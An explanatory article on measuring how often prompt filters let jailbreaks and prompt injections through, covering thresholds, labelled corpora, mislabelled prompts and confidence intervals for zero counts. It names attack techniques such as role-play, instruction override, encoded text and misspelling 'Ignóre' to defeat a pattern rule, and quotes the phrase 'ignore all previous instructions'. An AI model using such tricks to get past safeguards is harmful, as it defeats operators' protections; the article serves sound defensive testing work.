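# Measuring how often prompt filters let attacks through, and what a zero in a category shows

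## Prompt filters and labelled attack corpora

A prompt filter is software that reads the text sent to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and blocks or allows it before the model answers. Companies use filters because some people write prompts meant to make a model do things its developer has ruled out. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to override the model's safety training. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads for some other purpose, such as an email or a web page. Many papers call the filter a guardrail. Some guardrails also check the model's answers, which is a separate task with its own errors.

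Developers test a filter by running a collection of known attacks through it and counting how many it allows. The attacks are usually sorted into categories, and test reports often give a result for each category. How much a count can show depends on what the filter does with a prompt and how the collection was assembled.

### From text to a decision

A tutorial from the software company Red Hat, *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026), defines a filter at its simplest as any function that returns a yes-or-no decision about a piece of text. A rule that blocks every prompt longer than 100 characters would qualify. Many filters first give the prompt a score, usually between 0 and 1, and block it if the score reaches a set threshold. The documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* shows a score of 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a prompt that tells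 the model to ignore its previous instructions. Almost any threshold separates those two, but a threshold of 0.5 blocks a prompt that scores 0.6 and a threshold of 0.7 lets it through, so a filter's error rate depends on its threshold.

Whoever runs the application usually chooses the threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI on a filter that anyone can download, describes a classifier that supplies a signal, which the application uses to block the prompt, allow it, log it or send it to a human reviewer. A consumer chatbot and a research lab may reasonably set different thresholds on the same scores. Other filters return only a verdict, without a score. When Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters in *POLY-GUARD*, they left out every metric that needs a score, because many commercial products do not provide one. A tester who receives only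 verdicts cannot try another threshold on the same results.

Pattern rules are the easiest filters to build and inspect. In a Red Hat tutorial, the first filter has a single pattern, the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", and changing one letter to write "Ignóre" defeats it. A longer list of 35 patterns catches more of the obvious attacks but allows all four of the tutorial's subtler ones, including an invitation to play a game with an AI that has no filters. It also blocks a Dungeons and Dragons player who wants to play a kobold, because "roleplay as" is on the list.

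A small classifier replaces the list with a neural network trained on labelled examples. Red Hat's tutorial uses a version of DeBERTa, a network for classifying text, with 200 million parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and a threshold of 0.5. It takes about 90 milliseconds per prompt on a laptop. It correctly classified 12 of the 13 prompts that Red Hat tried by hand, but the invitation to play a game still got through.

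A language model can also serve as the classifier. NVIDIA built its *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) by further training Google's Gemma 3, a general model with four billion parameters, to write "safe" or "unsafe", followed on request by the categories that the prompt violates. An operator can also supply its own written policy for the model to apply. OpenAI's gpt oss safeguard works from a written policy in a similar way, but OpenAI says in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that such a model takes a lot of time and computing power. For its own internal version, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content to run it on.

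Thirteen prompts can show how a filter fails but are too few to measure how often. In a follow-up article, Red Hat ran the 35 patterns and the DeBERTa classifier on a much larger benchmark drawn from public datasets. The patterns blocked 16.5% of the attacks and the classifier blocked 82.3%. The patterns allowed 96.7% of the harmless prompts and the classifier allowed 97.7%. On this larger set, wrongful blocking was a minor fault of the pattern list compared with missed attacks, although the hand-picked prompts had made the two look equally serious.

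### How a labelled corpus is made

A labelled corpus begins with seeds, which are attack prompts that people wrote or collected independently of one another. Prompts collected from real traffic have realistic wording, but few of them are attacks. ToxicChat, a widely used set, consists of prompts that users typed into a public chatbot demo. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, only about 7% of ToxicChat's roughly 5,100 test prompts are toxic, which leaves about 350 for testing whether a filter catches toxic prompts.

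Commissioning new seed prompts avoids that problem but costs more per prompt. For Scale AI's *Fortress*, experts wrote about 1,010 adversarial prompts, 500 of them public, in three domains: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Each is paired with a harmless prompt, so testers can also check whether a system wrongly refuses harmless requests. Some test sets combine existing and new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study.

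The largest corpora use language models to write the examples. Kang and colleagues gathered more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law and cybersecurity. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help extract over 400 risk categories and over 1,000 specific rules. They then had models with weak safety training write examples that break a given rule, and produced a safe example on the same topic to match each one. The corpus has more than 100,000 safe and unsafe entries in total.

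A corpus can also be built by merging older ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced GuardZoo, which combines samples from nine datasets into 32,460 entries, with 15 categories of unsafe content ranging from hate speech to cyberattacks. The source datasets used different names for similar things, so the team relabelled every entry. Three commercial language models each gave a verdict and a list of categories, and the label stood only if all three agreed on both. They agreed on 20,133 entries, and human annotators decided the other 12,327 (38%).

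With that much disagreement, some labels in any corpus are bound to be wrong or at least arguable. The *HaloGuard 1.0* team reviewed its filter's remaining errors and concluded that most of the apparent missed attacks were mislabelled prompts. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that questionable labels account for a notable portion of a different filter's wrongful blocks. Both findings come from developers who benefit from blaming the benchmark for their own filter's errors, but the voting record in GuardZoo makes their claims plausible.

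Builders of attack corpora sort prompts in two main ways. Some sort by harm, meaning what the attacker wants, such as malware or help with fraud. Others sort by technique, meaning how the prompt tries to get past the defences, so a request for malware might fall under role-play in one case and encoded text in another. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, argues for sorting by technique, with fixed rules that assign every prompt to exactly one category. It says that informal collections cover attack families unevenly and label them inconsistently, which makes any claim about coverage hard to defend. Assigning each prompt to one category also prevents double counting. In GuardZoo, which sorts by harm, 35% of the unsafe entries belong to more than one category, so the category totals add up to more than the number of prompts, and a single missed attack can appear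 in several rows.

Many builders then multiply their seeds into variants. Kang and colleagues reworked prompts by adding a claim that the risk categories have changed, a distracting reasoning task, or a direct order for the filter to return a particular answer. Optimisation software then repeatedly revised the added text, using feedback from a model, until it worked better. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a training-data pipeline that can render one narrow topic as a direct request, a role-play or a hypothetical, at several levels of detail and in several formats. The resulting corpus spans 46 languages and expands 2,940 subcategories into about 1.26 million records, including harmless ones. MLCommons also recommends several variants per category, with documented rules for choosing them.

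### The four outcomes of a test

To test a filter with a labelled corpus, someone must specify which labels the filter should block. Red Hat's benchmark does this in a short configuration file. For one dataset, the file lists "jailbreak" as a label to block and "benign" as a label to pass. Each prompt then has one of four outcomes.

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack prompt** | Correct block | False allow |
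| **Harmless prompt** | False block | Correct allow |

The literature has several names for the two errors a filter can make. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 filters, reports a false-negative rate for unsafe content that gets through and a false-positive rate for safe content that the filter blocks. Artificial Analysis calls the two errors a "miss" and "over-refusal". "False allow" and "false block" are clearer terms, because the meaning of "positive" and "negative" depends on whether the tester is looking for attacks or for harmless prompts.

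A test that uses only the top row of the table is easy to pass. As Red Hat points out, a one-line function that blocks every prompt gets a perfect score on a corpus of only attacks. Such a function would also make the system behind it useless. A low count of false allows therefore means little without knowing how many harmless prompts the same filter blocks at the same threshold.

### No common standard

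Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, writes that there is "no common standard" for evaluating these filters. For its own comparison, it averaged results across three public datasets it had chosen, with 7,232 prompts in total. There is no agreed list of categories either. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, notes that several leading laboratories use a taxonomy from MLCommons as a reference point, while many organisations keep their own definitions.

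A filter's results can depend heavily on the choice of test. On *TRACE*, Google's ShieldGemma filters had false-block rates far above their false-allow rates, which suggests they are much too strict. On POLY-GUARD, Kang and colleagues found that the smaller of two ShieldGemma models caught 2.6% of the unsafe examples about messaging platforms and none of those about finance or law. The two tests use different prompts and categories. The two teams may also have given ShieldGemma different instructions, because it classifies text against a guideline that the tester supplies. Someone who read only one of the two results would get the wrong idea of how the filter errs.

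Work on shared standards is under way, mostly for models and whole systems. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) presents a risk taxonomy, developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, that covers five broad areas, namely cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The accompanying safety index measures whether models themselves refuse harmful requests, and it runs downloadable models without a separate safety classifier. The jailbreak benchmark in MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* compares a system's safety under attack with its safety in ordinary use. Neither the index nor the benchmark gives a false-allow rate for a filter on its own.

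### An example with 240 attacks

In an invented example, a company tests its filter at one fixed threshold on a corpus of 240 attack prompts. Each prompt belongs to exactly one of eight categories, which are defined by attack technique.

| Category | Technique | Attack prompts | False allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Role-play | 60 | 4 |
| B | Instruction override | 50 | 2 |
| C | Fictional framing | 40 | 0 |
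| D | False claim of authority | 30 | 0 |
| E | Encoded text | 25 | 0 |
| F | Switch of language | 15 | 0 |
| G | Request split into pieces | 12 | 0 |
| H | Misleading formatting | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **240** | **6** |

The company's engineers can start by studying the four role-play attacks and two instruction overrides that the filter missed. The other six categories had no misses, but the zero in category H is weaker evidence than the zero in category C because it comes from 8 prompts rather than 40. The summary "six categories fully covered" is consistent with every number in the table but hides this difference.

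## Counting false allows

A filter's false-allow rate is the number of attack prompts it allows divided by the number of attack prompts in the test. For a filter that blocks every prompt scoring at or above a threshold t, the formula is:

false-allow rate at t = (attack prompts that score below t) ÷ (all attack prompts in the test)

The false-allow rate equals one minus recall, where recall is the share of attacks that the filter blocks. Many papers report only recall, often under the name "true-positive rate".

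The company in the example counted 6 false allows among 240 attacks, a rate of 2.5%. Both counts depend on choices that the percentage doesn't show. The tester has to weight the categories, set the threshold, handle outputs that contain no verdict, and decide which prompts are really attacks.

### Pooled and unweighted rates

The 2.5% figure is a pooled rate, calculated over all 240 prompts. The company could instead compute a rate for each category and average the eight results. Role-play has a rate of 6.7% (4 of 60), instruction override has 4.0% (2 of 50) and the other six categories have zero, so the unweighted mean is 1.3%.

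The pooled rate is the chance that a prompt drawn at random from this corpus gets through. The unweighted mean is that chance if someone first picks one of the eight techniques at random, then a random prompt that uses it. The mean is lower here because category H, with 8 prompts, counts as much as role-play, with 60. The mean is also more sensitive to a single miss in a small category. One extra miss in category H would raise the pooled rate from 2.5% to 2.9%, but the unweighted mean from 1.3% to 2.9%.

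The rate at which real attacks will get through depends on which techniques attackers use, so neither number measures it. If 60% of attacks use role-play, 30% use instruction override and 10% use the other six techniques, the category rates in the example give 0.6 × 6.7% + 0.3 × 4.0%, or 5.2%. That is twice the pooled rate and four times the unweighted mean.

In published tests, the pooled rate can come almost entirely from one source. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested several filters on 41,981 attacks from three collections, but 36,075 of the attacks (86%) came from BIPIA, a collection of prompt injections. The larger version of Llama Prompt Guard 2 missed 93.2% of the pooled attacks at a threshold of 0.5, and that figure mostly reflects its performance on BIPIA. Lan and colleagues therefore also report results by dataset and treat the pooled figures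 as a summary of their particular mix of attacks.

Reporting both averages is easy. In *Gate AI*, a company's benchmark paper about its own filter, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) compute every headline measure both ways and treat a large gap as a sign that the filter does much better on some sources than on others.

### The threshold and the harmless prompts

Some real filters reach a false-allow rate of zero by blocking nearly everything. Lan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a second-stage reviewer and chose its threshold, 0.0527, mainly to avoid missing attacks. On the data they used to choose it, the reviewer missed no attacks but blocked 98.6% of the harmless prompts. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found two publicly available filters that were worse. Both flagged every harmless excerpt from README files, which describe software projects, and one flagged two out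 of five plain sentences like "The weather is nice today". Liu left both out of the comparison as unusable.

For most filters, moving the threshold to block fewer harmless inputs lets more attacks through, and vice versa. Liu measured this tradeoff for PIGuard, a small classifier, on simulated tool outputs. Tool outputs are the text an AI agent receives when it looks up, for example, an email or a calendar entry. At its default threshold, PIGuard allowed 26.9% of the outputs with hidden attacks and blocked 20.0% of the harmless ones. With the threshold set to block only 1% of the harmless outputs, it allowed 97.9% of the same attacks.

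A false-block rate of 20% would be intolerable in most products, because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 prompts are attacks. A filter that blocks 1% of harmless prompts will block 999 of them, about ten for every attack. False blocks disrupt more work when one task involves several checks. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs in a separate attack-free set. An agent often needs several outputs to finish a task, and Liu calculated that these false alarms would stop 59.8% of the tasks.

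The false-block rate depends on which prompts are sampled, and this in turn affects the false-allow rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that look for attacks in a language model's internal activity as it reads a prompt. They set each detector's threshold to block about 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts that real users had typed into a chatbot. One detector, MTK, blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the language model it was monitoring.

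Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead brought false blocks back to about 5%, but with Llama 2 as the model, it raised MTK's average false-allow rate over twelve families of attack from 3.5% to 43.0%. Both figures describe a filter "at a 5% false-block rate", but the 5% refers to different sets of harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found the gap again when they used equally small samples of real prompts, so the size of the calibration set does not explain it.

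The choice of threshold can affect individual categories even more than the average. One of the twelve families consists of 500 attacks that append an odd-looking string to a request. When MTK blocked 5.4% of real users' harmless prompts, it allowed 88.6% of this family. When it blocked 7.6%, it allowed none. The attacks had almost identical scores, so a small change in the threshold switched nearly all of them from allowed to blocked. The same family could therefore appear in a table as a serious weakness or as a zero, depending on the threshold.

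### Comparing two filters fairly

Suppose filter X allows 2% of attacks and blocks 6% of harmless prompts, while filter Y allows 5% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless prompts. X has the lower false-allow rate, but that may be only because it is stricter. To find out, a tester can raise X's threshold until it also blocks 1% of harmless prompts, then count its false allows again. If X now allows 9% of attacks, Y is the better filter for anyone who can accept only 1% false blocks. For someone who can accept 6%, X could easily be the better filter.

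Goehausen and Sousa apply this method to competitors that they cannot rerun. For each public dataset, they look up a competing filter's published false-block rate, adjust their own filter's threshold until it has the same rate on that dataset, and compare how well the two filters detect attacks. Often no false-block rate has been published. For three datasets where their main competitor's rate was missing, they assumed 1% and marked the rows. The method can't be used to compare filters on datasets with only harmless prompts, because the false-block rate is the only result there.

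The match also introduces a bias, which Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge. They choose the threshold on the same prompts they use to score the filter, so the choice can exploit chance features of that sample. As a partial remedy, they resample the prompts many times, choose the threshold again in some of the resamples, and call a difference noise if the competitor's score falls within the resulting range. A less visible problem is that their main table leaves out matched comparisons that would lower their own filter's score, except those with the main competitor.

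The bias is easiest to see when a tester sets the threshold exactly at the lowest score among all 240 attacks. The filter then blocks every attack in the corpus, so the false-allow rate is zero by construction. But a new attack of the same kind is equally likely to land at any rank among the 241 scores, so it has a 1 in 241 chance (0.4%) of scoring lowest and getting through. If the tester sets a separate threshold in the same way for category H, which has only 8 prompts, the chance for a new attack in that category is 1 in 9 (11%), even though the reported rate is still zero. Using one threshold for all categories prevents this, and Goehausen and Sousa use a single threshold across datasets for their headline results.

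Tuning on the harmless prompts causes a similar problem. Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used to report the result, and notes that this favours the filters, because a real user would have to choose the threshold in advance. It also makes the results unstable, because the main comparison had 585 harmless outputs and about six of them determined each threshold. For one general-purpose model that Liu prompted to act as a filter, the estimated false-allow rate was 45%, but a few harmless outputs with high scores meant it could be anywhere between 25% and 73%.

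The usual remedy is to set the threshold on one set of prompts, then measure on another without changing it. In the simple version that *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes, the threshold is the 99th percentile of a filter's scores on ordinary harmless prompts and isn't adjusted for any later test set. Lan and colleagues went further and fixed the models, the thresholds and the wording of their instructions before the main test.

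Freezing removes the bias but leaves some chance variation. With the 200 calibration prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues took from Dolly, a threshold meant to block 5% could by chance block up to about 9% of similar prompts. The threshold value is also a poor guide to how strict a filter is. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same network five times from different random starting points, and the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A reader therefore learns very little from "threshold 0.5" without the false-block rate it produced.

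### Outputs that are neither a block nor an allow

So far we have assumed that every prompt receives a verdict, but a filter may crash, take too long or return text that the surrounding software cannot interpret. Language models used as filters are especially prone to the last problem because they write their verdicts as text.

Richard Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* contains a large example. Young ran ten filters on 935 prompts that they should have blocked and 510 that they should have allowed, and used a set of rules to turn each output into a verdict. According to the error analysis, one filter, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, allowed only 12.5% of the harmful prompts. But the main results table shows that it correctly blocked 49.9% of them, so the remaining 37.6%, about 350 prompts, were counted as neither allowed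 nor blocked.

Some of these outputs came from Granite-Guardian answering the prompt like a chatbot instead of filtering it, which happened in 11.1% of all cases. In one case, it wrote the fake news article that the prompt requested. These replies can explain at most half of the gap, because even if they had all been to harmful prompts, they would make up only about 17% of the harmful prompts. The rest of the gap must come from outputs that could not be classified as either verdict under the rules.

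Young counts these outputs in two ways. The error analysis counts a false allow only when the filter gave an explicit "allow", which produces the 12.5%. The accuracy figures count anything other than a correct verdict as an error, so the caption to a chart of the two error rates gives the same filter a false-negative rate of 51%. The gap is smaller for harmless prompts, of which the filter allowed 65.7% and blocked 25.7%, leaving 8.6% without a verdict.

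When a filter's output is unreadable, whether the attack gets through depends on the application. Software can fail open, letting a prompt through unless the filter clearly outputs "block", or fail closed, stopping it unless the filter clearly outputs "allow". Young's figures give quite different results for the two, and a third result if the tester discards the unreadable outputs.

| Treatment of outputs without a verdict | False-allow rate | False-block rate |
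|---|---|---|
| Block the prompt (fail closed) | 12.5% | 34.3% |
| Allow the prompt (fail open) | 50.1% | 25.7% |
| Leave the prompt out of the count | 20.0% | 28.1% |

The error analysis pairs 12.5% with 25.7%, the better number from each of the first two rows, while the chart's caption pairs 51% with 34%, the worse number from each. No application that has to either block or allow could produce either pair. The choice of number also affects how filters rank. At 12.5%, Granite-Guardian looks safer than Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter in the study, which failed to block 18.0% of the harmful prompts. But if the application fails open, Granite-Guardian lets through almost three times as many harmful prompts as Qwen3Guard-8B.

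More than one filter showed this gap. Across all the filters, 56.9% of the jailbreaks that Young took from one public collection ended in some kind of error, but only 45.9% ended in an explicit "allow". A tester can avoid the ambiguity by running the filter inside the software that will use it, with that software's real rule for unclear outputs, and by reporting the number of unclear outputs separately.

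Time limits create the same problem. In tests by Lan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 took 3.9 seconds on average to judge a prompt, and more than 6.6 seconds for the slowest 5%. An application that waited at most five seconds would get no verdict on more than one prompt in twenty, and if it failed open, any attacks among them would pass. A test without a time limit would not detect false allows caused by timeouts.

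Length limits are harder to notice because the filter still returns a normal verdict. Most of the filters in Liu's study had limits of between 512 and 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and for most of them Liu cut off anything longer. If the attack comes after the cut, the filter returns "allow" without having read it. That verdict counts as a false allow if the deployed filter cuts its input in the same place. If the deployed filter reads long inputs in sections, the verdict is an artefact of the test.

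Some systems have a deliberate third output, which sends uncertain prompts to a reviewer. The filter's false-allow rate can't be counted until the reviewer has decided on those prompts. When Lan and colleagues paired three filters with their GPT-5.5 reviewer, each pair got its false-allow rate down to 1% only after sending more than 91.8% of all prompts to the reviewer. At that point the systems were blocking between 40.6% and 45.8% of harmless prompts. The low false-allow rate came almost entirely from the reviewer, which was using the threshold that had blocked nearly everything in calibration.

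### Prompts with the wrong label

The denominator of the false-allow rate should contain only attacks, but some prompts labelled as attacks are duds, meaning that a full and helpful answer would harm nobody. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, ten in each of 16 categories. The adult-content category included a request for tips on using dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that one could not be answered without clearly violating the OpenAI policy on which the category was based, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine.

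Duds that the filter blocks add to the denominator without testing the filter. If a share d of n prompts are duds and the filter blocks all of them, only n(1 − d) prompts are real attacks. This matters most for a category with no false allows, where the sample size is the only evidence. Category C in the example has no false allows in 40 prompts, so the highest true rate compatible with the data at 95% confidence is 7.2%, an upper bound derived in the next section. If 20% of the prompts are duds, only 32 real attacks remain and the bound rises to 8.9%.

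That loss is tolerable, but losses matter more in a small category. For a filter that blocked all ten political prompts, the upper bound on the false allow rate would be 26% if all ten were real attacks, and 31% without the two that are clearly fine. If only the one clear violation counts, the bound is 95%, so the category gives almost no evidence of how often the filter lets attacks through.

Duds can also push the rate up, because allowing one counts as a false allow even though the filter was right to allow it. Suppose 12 of the 60 role-play prompts in the example are duds. If the filter blocked all 12, its four misses were real and the true rate is 4 of 48, or 8.3%, rather than 6.7%. If three of the four misses were duds, the true rate is 1 of 48, or 2.1%. The tester cannot tell whether the measured rate is too high or too low without reading the prompts.

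Checking only the false allows for duds probably makes the rate look too low, because the blocked prompts probably contain duds too. A developer might check only the false allows because there are so few of them. If three of the six in the example are duds, removing them gives a rate of 3 in 237, or 1.3%. But if 20% of the 234 blocked prompts are also duds, about 190 real attacks remain and the rate is 1.6%. The difference is modest here and grows with the share of duds. HaloGuard 1.0 reports a review of remaining errors that is open to this objection, unless the correct blocks were checked just as carefully.

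People also disagree about what counts as an attack. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. They agreed with the original label on 72.5% of the prompts, changed 12.3% from harmful to safe, and changed 15.2% from safe to harmful. The second group distorts the false block rate, because a filter that correctly blocks a disguised attack labelled safe is recorded as making a false block. Disguise seems to explain some of the disagreement, since annotators changed 18.7% of the prompts written to be adversarial from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others.

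Corpus builders differ in how they handle disputed prompts. Mo and colleagues gave their human annotators written definitions and standard examples for settling disputes. *DT-Guard* (2026), which describes a training set for a filter, gives prompts with a split vote a third label, "Borderline". A tester who sets such prompts aside gets cleaner labels but probably an easier test, because the remaining attacks are the ones that everybody recognises. If language models cast the votes, the remaining attacks may be the ones that a filter built on a similar model would recognise. It seems safer to report the rate both with and without the disputed prompts than to pick one.

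High agreement between annotators does not show that a label is right. For the 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study, annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. One category, made up of borderline cases, includes a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. The filters as a group allowed 87.8% of the prompts in this category, and the study counts those as false negatives. The annotators may have applied the rule consistently, but many people would want a chatbot to answer the question about chemicals.

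### From a false allow to a successful attack

When a filter allows an attack, the model behind it may still refuse, or fail to do what the attacker wanted. Shire and Kim define success in their benchmark strictly as getting past the filter, and leave out what happens afterwards, because it depends on the model and the application. The two quantities are related by a simple product:

share of attacks that succeed = share that the filter allows × share of those that the model then carries out

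If the filter in the example allows 2.5% of attacks and the model complies with 40% of those, 1.0% of attacks succeed. The company may care most about the 1.0%, but it is a poor measure of the filter. It would double if the company switched to a model that complied with 80% of the allowed attacks, even with the same filter.

End-to-end rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets, and studies often differ on this without making it obvious. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first method produced 392 answers to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the second produced only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 will be harmful is 98%. In their own test on a small Llama 2 model, simply asking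 each harmful question 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up, succeeded at least once for 83% of the questions. The false-allow rate defined here can be compared only with a percentage of single attempts, not with the percentage of requests that ever succeed.

The larger difficulty is that someone has to decide whether an answer was harmful. A filter's verdict can be read directly from its output, but an end-to-end test needs a judge to read the model's answers, and the judge is usually another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result when the judge makes mistakes. If the true success rate is a, the judge detects a share s of the real successes, and it wrongly flags a share f of the failures, then:

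expected measured rate = s × a + f × (1 − a)

When successes are rare, the failures a judge wrongly flags can outnumber the successes it detects. If the true rate is 1%, a judge that detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures gives a measured rate of 5.9% on average. Something similar may happen with real judges. Tehabsim and colleagues examined 40 answers that the automated judging from HarmBench, a public benchmark, had marked as harmful. Only three contained harm that someone could act on. They therefore present their detection rates as the share of attack prompts detected, and make no claim about how much harm the detectors prevented.

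A judge that reported no successes raised no false alarms, so its only possible errors are missed successes. If the true success rate is a and the judge detects a share s of real successes, each attack is recorded as a success with probability s × a. The upper bound from the data applies to that product. With no recorded successes in 40 attacks, s × a is at most 7.2%, so a is at most 7.2% divided by s. This bound is 9.0% if the judge detects 80% of real successes and 14.4% if it detects half. Dud prompts raise the bound further. If 20% of the 40 prompts were duds and the judge detects 80% of successes, the bound is 11.2%.

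None of this helps a tester who does not know s, and a judge's overall agreement with people is a poor substitute for it. If 99% of attacks fail, a judge that always answers "failed" will agree with human readers 99% of the time and detect no successful attacks. Measures such as kappa correct for this, but Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that they still do not make a judge's raw scores safe to analyse. For yes-or-no verdicts, spurious differences between systems became less common as kappa rose, but did not disappear. For ratings on a scale, the risk was often worst at agreement of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect.

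Arawjo recommends correcting the judge with a small sample of human labels, using prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, people label a random sample of the answers. The tester subtracts the judge's success rate on that sample from the human-labeled rate, then adds the difference to the judge's rate on all the answers. Suppose the judge marks none of 240 answers as successes, and people who read 60 of them find one that it missed. The corrected estimate is 0 + 1/60, or 1.7%. The sample must be random, and Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels.

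A random sample gives a poor estimate of s when successful attacks are this rare, because most of the answers in it will be plain refusals. To estimate s, a tester needs a separate set of answers that people have confirmed as harmful, ideally from the same model and the same kinds of attack. If the judge flags 18 of 20 such answers, s is around 90%, with a wide margin of error.

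## Confidence intervals when few or no attacks get through

The filter in the example blocked all 8 attacks in category H. It may stop every attack of that kind, but a filter that lets one in ten through would still have a 43% chance of blocking all eight. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates compatible with a count such as 0 of 8. The usual methods roughly agree when many attacks are blocked and many get through. When none get through, two of the most popular methods fail completely, and the others give upper limits between 25% and 37% for the same eight prompts.

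### What a 95% interval promises

The true rate is the share of attacks the filter would allow across the whole population of prompts the tester sampled from. Most filters give much the same verdict each time they process the same prompt, so the uncertainty comes mainly from which prompts ended up in the sample.

Suppose many testers each drew their own 40 attacks from this population and computed a 95% confidence interval. If the method works, at least about 95% of their intervals will contain the true rate. The share that do is the method's interval coverage. Coverage is a property of the method, so a tester who gets an interval of 0% to 9% can't conclude that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside it. That conclusion requires a credible interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics and needs an assumption about how plausible each rate was before the test. Bowyer, Aitchison and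 Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people often confuse the two kinds of interval.

A two-sided 95% interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A one-sided upper bound allows the whole 5% at the upper end, which suits a safety claim because the main concern is that the filter lets through more attacks than reported. Both assume that the tester drew the prompts independently, which is not true of variants of one seed prompt.

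### Two intervals that shrink to nothing

Most textbooks teach the normal interval, also called the Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in Bowyer and colleagues' title), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. If p̂ is the measured rate among n prompts, the 95% interval is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

For the role-play category, with 4 false allows in 60, this formula gives 0.4% to 13.0%. For instruction override, with 2 in 50, it gives −1.4% to 9.4%, although a rate can't be negative. For the six categories with no false allows, p̂ is zero, so the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whether the category had 8 prompts or 8,000. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) also notes that the interval has zero width in this case, and that this is absurd because a population with a rate above zero can easily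 produce a sample with a rate of zero.

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. It draws thousands of new samples from the original results, with replacement, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of their rates. In category C, all 40 results are blocks, so every new sample is also 40 blocks and the interval is again 0% to 0%. The bootstrap still understates the uncertainty when there is one false allow in 40 results, giving an upper limit of 7.5%, compared with 13.2% from the exact method described below.

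Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* uses the bootstrap with 10,000 resamples and wrongly describes it as robust "even for accuracy values near 0 or 1", where the bootstrap fails. This does not affect the headline results. For the best filter, which was right on 85.3% of 1,445 prompts, Young reports an interval of 83.4% to 87.1%, and the normal formula gives almost the same interval. But several of Young's attack categories have only ten prompts. If a filter blocked all ten in one of them, the bootstrap interval for its accuracy would be 100% to 100%, even though the data would be compatible with a false-allow rate as high as 26%.

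Arawjo measured how often such failures occur by simulating tests with true rates between 2% and 98%. In the worst combination of rate and sample size, the normal and bootstrap intervals each contained the true rate only 16.6% of the time. A similar figure can be calculated directly. If a filter lets through 2% of attacks and is tested on ten, it has an 82% chance of blocking all of them. When it does, both methods return an interval that excludes 2%, so their intervals can contain the true rate at most 18% of the time. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for samples smaller than 100.

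A larger sample does not always make the normal interval reliable, because its accuracy depends on how many false allows the tester can expect to see. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023), the 95% normal interval captured the true rate in only 85.8% of 1,000 simulated samples with five expected events each. A tester who runs 500 attacks against a filter that allows 1% of them can also expect five false allows, so the interval would have a similar problem.

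### The exact bound and the rule of three

When no attack gets through, a reliable upper bound takes one line of algebra. A filter with true rate p blocks a single attack with probability 1 − p, so it blocks n independent attacks with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which that probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For category H, n is 8 and 0.05^(1/8) is 0.688, so the upper bound is 1 − 0.688, or 31.2%. If the true rate were any higher, the filter would have had less than a 5% chance of blocking all eight attacks.

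This is the simplest case of the Clopper-Pearson method, which statisticians call exact because it uses the true probability of each count instead of a bell-curve approximation. When some attacks get through, the upper bound is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer, and calculating it requires software. The bound is 14.6% for the 4 false allows in 60 role-play attacks, 12.1% for the 2 in 50 instruction overrides, and 4.9% for the 6 in the whole corpus of 240.

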